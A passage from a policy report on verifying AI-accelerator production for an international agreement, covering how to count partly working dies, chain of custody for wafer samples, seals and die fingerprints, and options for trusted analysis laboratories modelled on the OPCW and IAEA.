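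A better rule would start from the full design capability and subtract only what inspectors confirm is permanently gone. Suppose inspectors confirm that fuses have permanently disabled the inactive cores in all 40 packaged chips, but can't confirm that the H20's lower speed per core is permanent. They would count the 30 H100s in full and each H20 as 78/132 of an H100, for a total of 35.9. The scrap would add nothing once inspectors had watched the manufacturer destroy it. This rule would give manufacturers a reason to use fuses instead of firmware, since they would get credit only for limits that nobody could remove.

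### Scrap dies that still partly work

A die that fails every current product's requirements can still be made into a useful accelerator. The eight partly working dies on the example wafer have too few cores even for the 114-core version of the H100, so the manufacturer can honestly record them as failures. But if their other circuits work, each could provide about 82% of an H100's computing power. Over a year, the example fab would produce 480,000 such dies, equivalent to about 393,000 H100s. Turning them into usable accelerators would require memory and packaging.

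Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep rejected dies. According to the NVIDIA patent, the company may store discarded chips for future products with lower performance. A GH100 die with 108 working cores would have had too few for an H100 in 2022 but more than enough for the H20 two years later.

An ordinary retest won't expose a hidden stockpile of these dies, because each one will fail again. The inspector has to test the cores individually and record how many work. This is easiest at wafer sort, before the packaging plant separates the rejected dies from the good ones.

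Shavit proposes tracking wafers and dies at every step from the fab to the final owner, with the most recent holder responsible for any that go missing. Rejected dies should be destroyed in front of an inspector. Until they are, an agreement should count them by their working cores, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

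## Custody of samples and the laboratories that analyse them

Examining a die provides evidence about a fab only if the die came from the wafer that the inspector selected. A fab that hides accelerators among its network switches also makes genuine switch dies, so it always has some that it could substitute for a sample. The inspecting body therefore has to track each sample from selection to the final report, and it needs laboratories that both sides consider competent and honest.

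### From the draw to the laboratory

Suppose the random draw selects wafer 14 of a lot that the fab has declared as accelerators. The fab's transport system brings the lot's carrier to a sorting machine, where a robot arm lifts out the wafer. A fab employee runs the machine while the inspector watches. In chemical-weapons inspections, too, the site's staff normally take each sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence. Having an employee run the sorting machine also protects the other 24 wafers, which a visitor could easily contaminate.

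The inspector reads the engraved number with their own camera, photographs both sides of the wafer, and records the slot and the time. Both parties sign the record and keep a cryptographic hash of the photographs, so that neither can replace them unnoticed later. The wafer then goes into a single-wafer container, and each party attaches its own seal.

A seal is meant to show that somebody has opened a container, not to prevent it. Practised people can open and restore many ordinary seals within minutes, so a good seal has a feature that is hard to copy. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have random marks inside, which staff photograph before use and check when the seal comes back to headquarters. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a new type that inspectors can check on the spot is gradually replacing them.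 A new electronic seal is in use at eight facilities in four countries, and laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area are in use at five. The agency reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems worked more than 99.9% of the time, but that figure measures breakdowns, not resistance to tampering.

The wafer is then cut up while the inspector watches. A wafer of H100-sized chips has about 63 dies, so two laboratories could receive 20 each, another 20 could become the reserve sample, and three could stay with the fab. With 20 dies, a laboratory can strip a different die down to each of 20 layers. The inspector should assign the dies at random. If the wafer carries several designs, every share needs dies of each design.

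The reserve stays in a cabinet that both sides have sealed, and nobody opens it unless the laboratories disagree or the fab disputes a result. The reserve protects an honest fab from a laboratory's mistake and stops a dishonest one from falsely blaming the laboratory. Imaging all the layers of one die could take 40 days with a single fast microscope, so the parties would have to keep reserves for several months.

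A packaged accelerator is harder to split because it usually holds only one or two computing dies. The reserve sample then has to be another chip from the same wafer, which the inspector finds through its identifier.

Most samples would need less handling, because only about 72 of the 720 wafers in the yearly plan carry declared accelerators that might need delayering. The inspector could photograph most of the other finished wafers, image them in infrared and return them, and the packaging plant could set aside a few dies from each under seal.

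### Opportunities for a swap

| Stage | Possible swap | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Between the draw and the pickup | The fab puts a decoy in the slot and engraves the expected number on it | A fingerprint taken when the wafer entered the line, and a camera on the carrier after the draw |
| Cutting the wafer | Someone exchanges a tray of dies | Fingerprints of several dies before and after cutting |
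| Transport | Someone opens the container and replaces the contents | Seals from both sides and an escort |
| Storage at the laboratory | Staff exchange or damage the dies | A fingerprint check just before delayering, and the reserve sample |
| After imaging | Someone replaces the images | A hash of each image as the microscope records it, and a second laboratory |

The fab's best opportunity to substitute a decoy wafer is before the pickup, because it controls the building, the transport system and the laser that engraves the wafer numbers. Using a second laboratory wouldn't expose the substitution, since both would receive dies from the decoy.

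### Fingerprints for wafers and dies

An engraved number is easy to copy, but the pits that the laser leaves differ in fine detail from wafer to wafer. An inspector's camera at the start of the line could photograph the pits on every blank wafer, and a decoy with a copied number would not match the photograph. The hypothetical fab starts 600,000 wafers a year, or one every 53 seconds, which is slow enough for an automatic camera. Researchers would need to test whether the details remain recognisable after three months of deposition, etching and polishing.

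The pattern of failed dies at wafer sort provides another fingerprint, which the inspector can check by retesting a few dies.

Once the saw has separated the dies, each one needs its own identifier. The saw leaves random nicks along the edges of each die, and photographs of these nicks through an optical microscope can identify it. This works for any product, even if the die is faulty. The inspector should take the photographs as soon as the cutting ends, before the dies leave the room.

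A working die can also provide an electrical fingerprint. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), a paper on processors that protect data from whoever owns the processor, describes circuits called physical unclonable functions (PUFs). Like the GPU fingerprints described earlier, a PUF relies on uncontrollable manufacturing differences. One type compares the speeds of pairs of identically designed circuits, and each comparison yields one bit.

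A PUF's answers are slightly noisy, so the inspector has to allow for some errors. Suppose a PUF gives 128 bits and 5% of them change between readings. A second reading of the same die would differ from the first in about six bits, while a reading of another die would differ in about 64. A limit of 30 differing bits would separate the two cases almost perfectly.

Bellemare notes that attackers have defeated PUFs with a very large set of questions and answers by using machine learning to imitate the circuit. PUFs with only a few answers are widely used commercially, mainly to generate keys. They suit custody well enough if the inspector takes both readings with trusted equipment.

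A dishonest chipmaker could instead build a circuit that looks like a PUF from outside but returns a stored number, which it could copy onto a decoy. A laboratory could discover this by taking apart another die of the same design. Bellemare also treats the manufacturer as a possible adversary, and proposes combining PUFs with open designs and microscope images.

The laboratory has to check a die's fingerprints before it starts work, because thinning and delayering destroy them. A wafer taken midway through production has no working circuits, so its custody depends on physical marks alone.

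### The chemical-weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has run a network of outside laboratories for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. If the inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories have to examine it, and any unused material goes back to the OPCW.

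OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard and must have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every calendar year.

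A laboratory that fails may lose its designation or only be suspended, but either way it receives no more samples from real inspections. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026. The OPCW publishes every grade, and four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or D among their latest three. Even established national laboratories can fall short, and an inspecting body would not find out without regular tests.

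According to slides by Atas, each participant in a chemical weapons proficiency test receives two sets of three items: a sample, a blank made of the same material, and a control. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes the test at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, where chemists have 15 days to identify suspect compounds in six samples. The samples could contain a practically unlimited range of compounds. Preparing a test takes much longer. Britain's defence laboratory spent months checking the quality of the samples for one round, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

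According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the tests also cover the chain of custody. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories work on a particular case, so it is harder for a government to pressure them.

### The IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories

Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect traces of nuclear material. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, reports that the sampling programme began in January 1996 and collected some 2,000 swipes from over 100 facilities in its first five years.

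The IAEA (2016) says it removes the country and place names from each swipe's label. Its staff screen the swipe for radioactivity and the main elements present, then send it to laboratories in member states. The staff also mix in blind control samples whose composition the agency knows, so a laboratory can't take more care with the controls than with the real samples.

The IAEA counts 26 qualified laboratories in its network. They are run by 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and by the European Commission. The IAEA organises regular exercises in which laboratories measure the same material and compare results. Most of the network's laboratories are probably not independent of governments. SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories* says that the US members are six Department of Energy laboratories and one military laboratory.

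The IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, handles nearly all the samples of nuclear material. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reports that the laboratory could take no more than 20% of the environmental samples, and that the number of these samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network of laboratories hardly grew.

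One large fab would produce more samples than that, 720 wafers a year, but only the 72 from declared accelerators would need much microscope time.

### What carries over to chips

Blind controls would work well for chips and could be cheap. Making a wafer with a hidden change would require new masks, but the inspecting body could instead give a laboratory an unaltered die and a reference layout with a few cells changed, as in the 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues. A laboratory that reported a perfect match would fail. To test whether a laboratory notices a substituted design, the body could send a die of one product with the paperwork for another.

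Three control dies with ten changes each would be a reasonable test if the examiners included subtle changes. Each control takes as long to image as a real sample.

The OPCW's 15-day deadline would be unrealistic for a whole accelerator, though a laboratory with a many-beam microscope might meet it. For routine tests, the examiners could choose a small region of the die after it arrives and ask the laboratory to compare only that region.

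Chip samples can also be split, as a chemist splits a liquid, because a wafer already holds dozens of copies of the same circuit. Destroying one die therefore doesn't prevent a second analysis, unless the suspected change affects only that die. If a single chip was changed after manufacture, destroying it would also destroy the evidence, so the laboratory has to record images at every step.

Anonymous labels would be much less useful for dies than for swipes. A laboratory may not know where a swipe came from if the label doesn't name the place, but an engineer can often recognise a chip from its floorplan, and many dies have a part number in the metal. The inspecting body can still hide which fab and lot the die came from, and whether it is a control.

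The most serious difference is that an industrial chemical sample may contain a trade secret, while a complete set of images of an accelerator shows its entire physical design. A competitor could use the images to learn how the chip works, and an intelligence agency could use them to look for weaknesses in its security circuits.

### Comparing a secret layout

A laboratory needs the declared layout to make a close comparison, and the company will want to keep that file from leaking. A cryptographic hash of the file can prove that the company hasn't changed it since declaring the design. The hash can't replace the file in the comparison, because images of silicon never match a drawing exactly and any difference produces an unrelated hash.

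One solution is to keep the layout on a sealed computer without a network connection. The laboratory loads its images, and the computer reports only whether they match the layout or where they differ from it. Researchers in nuclear arms control call this an information barrier. They developed it so that an inspector could confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design.

The company would worry that the computer keeps a hidden copy of the file, and the inspector would worry that its program always reports a match. The inspector can test the program with blind controls, by loading images of a die that shouldn't match. Both sides should also be able to read the program and check that the computer is running it.

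The images need protecting as well as the layout, because they contain much of the same information. At the pixel sizes used earlier, the images of all 20 layers of an H100-sized die would fill about 350 terabytes. A rule against taking storage devices out of the laboratory would make it hard to remove the whole set, but someone could still smuggle out the images of a small security circuit.

The parties can also limit what any one laboratory sees. The inspecting body could give the laboratory only the layers it needs, or cut the die and send a piece. If the laboratory is checking standard cells, the inspecting body could leave the wiring out of the layout file. The fab's experts and the inspector could check the reference cells together.

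### Cut-and-choose

Cut-and-choose is a method from cryptography for accepting goods from a supplier you don't trust. The supplier prepares a batch, and the recipient picks a random part of it to open and examine, which destroys the goods if they are chips. If everything in that part is sound, the recipient accepts the rest.

Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 accelerators for a data centre that both parties will rely on. The recipient picks 100 at random, destroys them in the course of examining them, and finds nothing wrong. If the supplier altered one chip, there was a 90% chance that it was not among those examined. If the supplier altered ten, the chance that none of them was examined was about 35%. The table shows how many altered chips the original batch would have to contain for the examination to have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

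| Chips destroyed | Chips accepted | Altered chips needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 258 |
| 100 | 900 | 29 |
| 500 | 500 | 5 |
| 900 | 100 | 2 |

The method can therefore show that a batch probably contains few altered chips, but not that it contains none. The yearly sample at the example fab works on the same principle.

If the laboratory misses 20% of altered chips, the sample size in the second row rises from 29 to about 36. The supplier must deliver the whole batch before the draw, and the accepted chips must stay in custody until someone installs them. Otherwise, the supplier could replace good chips with altered ones after the examination.

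Cut-and-choose does not protect against a backdoor in the approved design, because the destroyed and accepted chips would all contain it. It also does not limit how many chips the supplier made outside the batch.

Cryptographers usually apply the method to digital data, where opening half the copies wastes almost nothing. If a few bad copies survive, they can still run the same calculation on all the remaining copies and take the majority answer. A data centre could do this with chips, but it would have to do the work several times. This would expose a chip that gives wrong answers, but not one that gives right answers and secretly leaks data.

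The method may be more practical for the inspectors' own equipment. If the inspecting body brings ten identical cameras or comparison computers, the host can choose five to take apart and let the inspectors use the others. Ordinary computers are cheap compared with accelerators, so the host could afford to examine a large share of them.

### Commercial laboratories

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis, the two firms behind the best-known Huawei teardowns, already sell analyses of advanced chips. SemiAnalysis built its laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, over about 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner announced the laboratory in June 2026 and said it had already earned revenue from teardowns of data-centre chips, including a stack of optical and electronic dies made for a large TSMC customer.

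DAC's *Decoding from Token to Lithography* (2026), a notice for a conference talk, describes the laboratory's equipment: tools for grinding, chemical etching and ion-beam milling, an X-ray tomography machine, and scanning and transmission electron microscopes. This equipment is enough to identify a manufacturing process and to expose and photograph parts of a die. Comparing 72 whole accelerators a year would take more microscopes.

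Public accounts don't give the laboratory's cost, but tens of millions of dollars would be plausible, because a single advanced electron microscope can cost millions. At $10,000 a wafer, the example fab's yearly output is worth $6 billion, so even a $50 million laboratory would cost less than 1% of one year's production. The 18 months matter more than the cost, since an agreement could come into force before its laboratories were ready.

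TechInsights, based in Ottawa, has much longer experience. Ahmad and Wagner, who work for its new rival, say it has had "virtually no credible competition for decades" and has invested too little in equipment. They also say its private-equity owners are selling it, but Tom's Hardware reported that the sale had not been officially confirmed.

Neither firm would look neutral to China. On 9 October 2025, China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, says the listing covers TechInsights and nine subsidiaries,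 and shows no removal date.

A spokesperson for the ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed entities of engaging in military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, making "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson did not specify which accusation applied to TechInsights. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) connects the listing with the firm's work on Huawei. A Chinese fab could not legally give TechInsights a layout file while the ban lasts.

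These announcements place no such ban on SemiAnalysis, but it is an American firm that also publishes research on the chip industry. Both companies profit from telling clients what is inside other companies' chips. A treaty laboratory would need staff who did no commercial work on the designs they inspected, and rules on where those staff could work afterwards. The firms could help more easily by training the staff or by preparing control samples from chips that anyone can buy.

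### Neutral, national and joint laboratories

The parties could send samples to laboratories in countries that both trust. Switzerland, for example, is neutral and hosts a laboratory designated to analyse chemical-weapons samples, but a neutral country doesn't necessarily have the equipment or experience to examine a five-nanometre chip. The inspecting body would probably have to pay for new laboratories and test them for some time before relying on them. Dies would have to cross borders, and so would the layouts unless the comparison computer stayed at the fab. Export controls would need to exempt these transfers, because US rules require a licence to send advanced accelerators to many countries.

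Each party could instead examine the samples in its own laboratory. Each government would trust its own staff, and the work could start sooner where the equipment already exists. But each would hand its rival physical copies of its most valuable chips. The results could also be useless in a dispute if the inspected country's laboratory always reported a match and the other country's always reported a violation.

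A third laboratory could settle such disputes by examining the reserve. Suppose three honest laboratories each find 80% of real violations and raise a false alarm on 5% of compliant samples, with independent errors. If two of them examine every sample and the third decides when they disagree, together they detect about 90% of violations and wrongly flag only 0.7% of compliant samples. But if the two national laboratories always contradict each other, the third decides every case, and the system is no more accurate than the third laboratory alone.

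A joint laboratory at the fab would protect designs best, because neither the layout nor the images would leave the site. The IAEA already jointly operates an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan for nuclear material samples collected there. It also uses a portable measuring system at uranium enrichment plants, which avoids the delays of shipping samples. Few fabs make advanced accelerators, so building a laboratory at each would be feasible.

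The host would control the building, the electricity and access at night, so it would have chances to tamper with the microscopes or the computer. Inspectors would need to seal the equipment whenever they left, watch it with their own cameras and run blind controls often. Staff from both sides should work on each sample together, and each side should keep a sealed record of the images on site.

A neutral laboratory could check the joint laboratory's work without receiving the layout or a whole chip. After the joint laboratory had committed to its images of a die, the inspecting body would randomly choose a region of 0.1 mm², cut that piece from a reserve die of the same wafer, and send it to the neutral laboratory. The neutral laboratory would image the piece and return the pictures to the fab, where both sides would compare them with the joint laboratory's images and the layout. The piece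 would cover about 0.01% of an H100-sized die. If the joint laboratory had faked images of the whole die, checking any region would probably reveal it, but a fake confined to one small circuit would usually go undetected unless the inspecting body chose that circuit.
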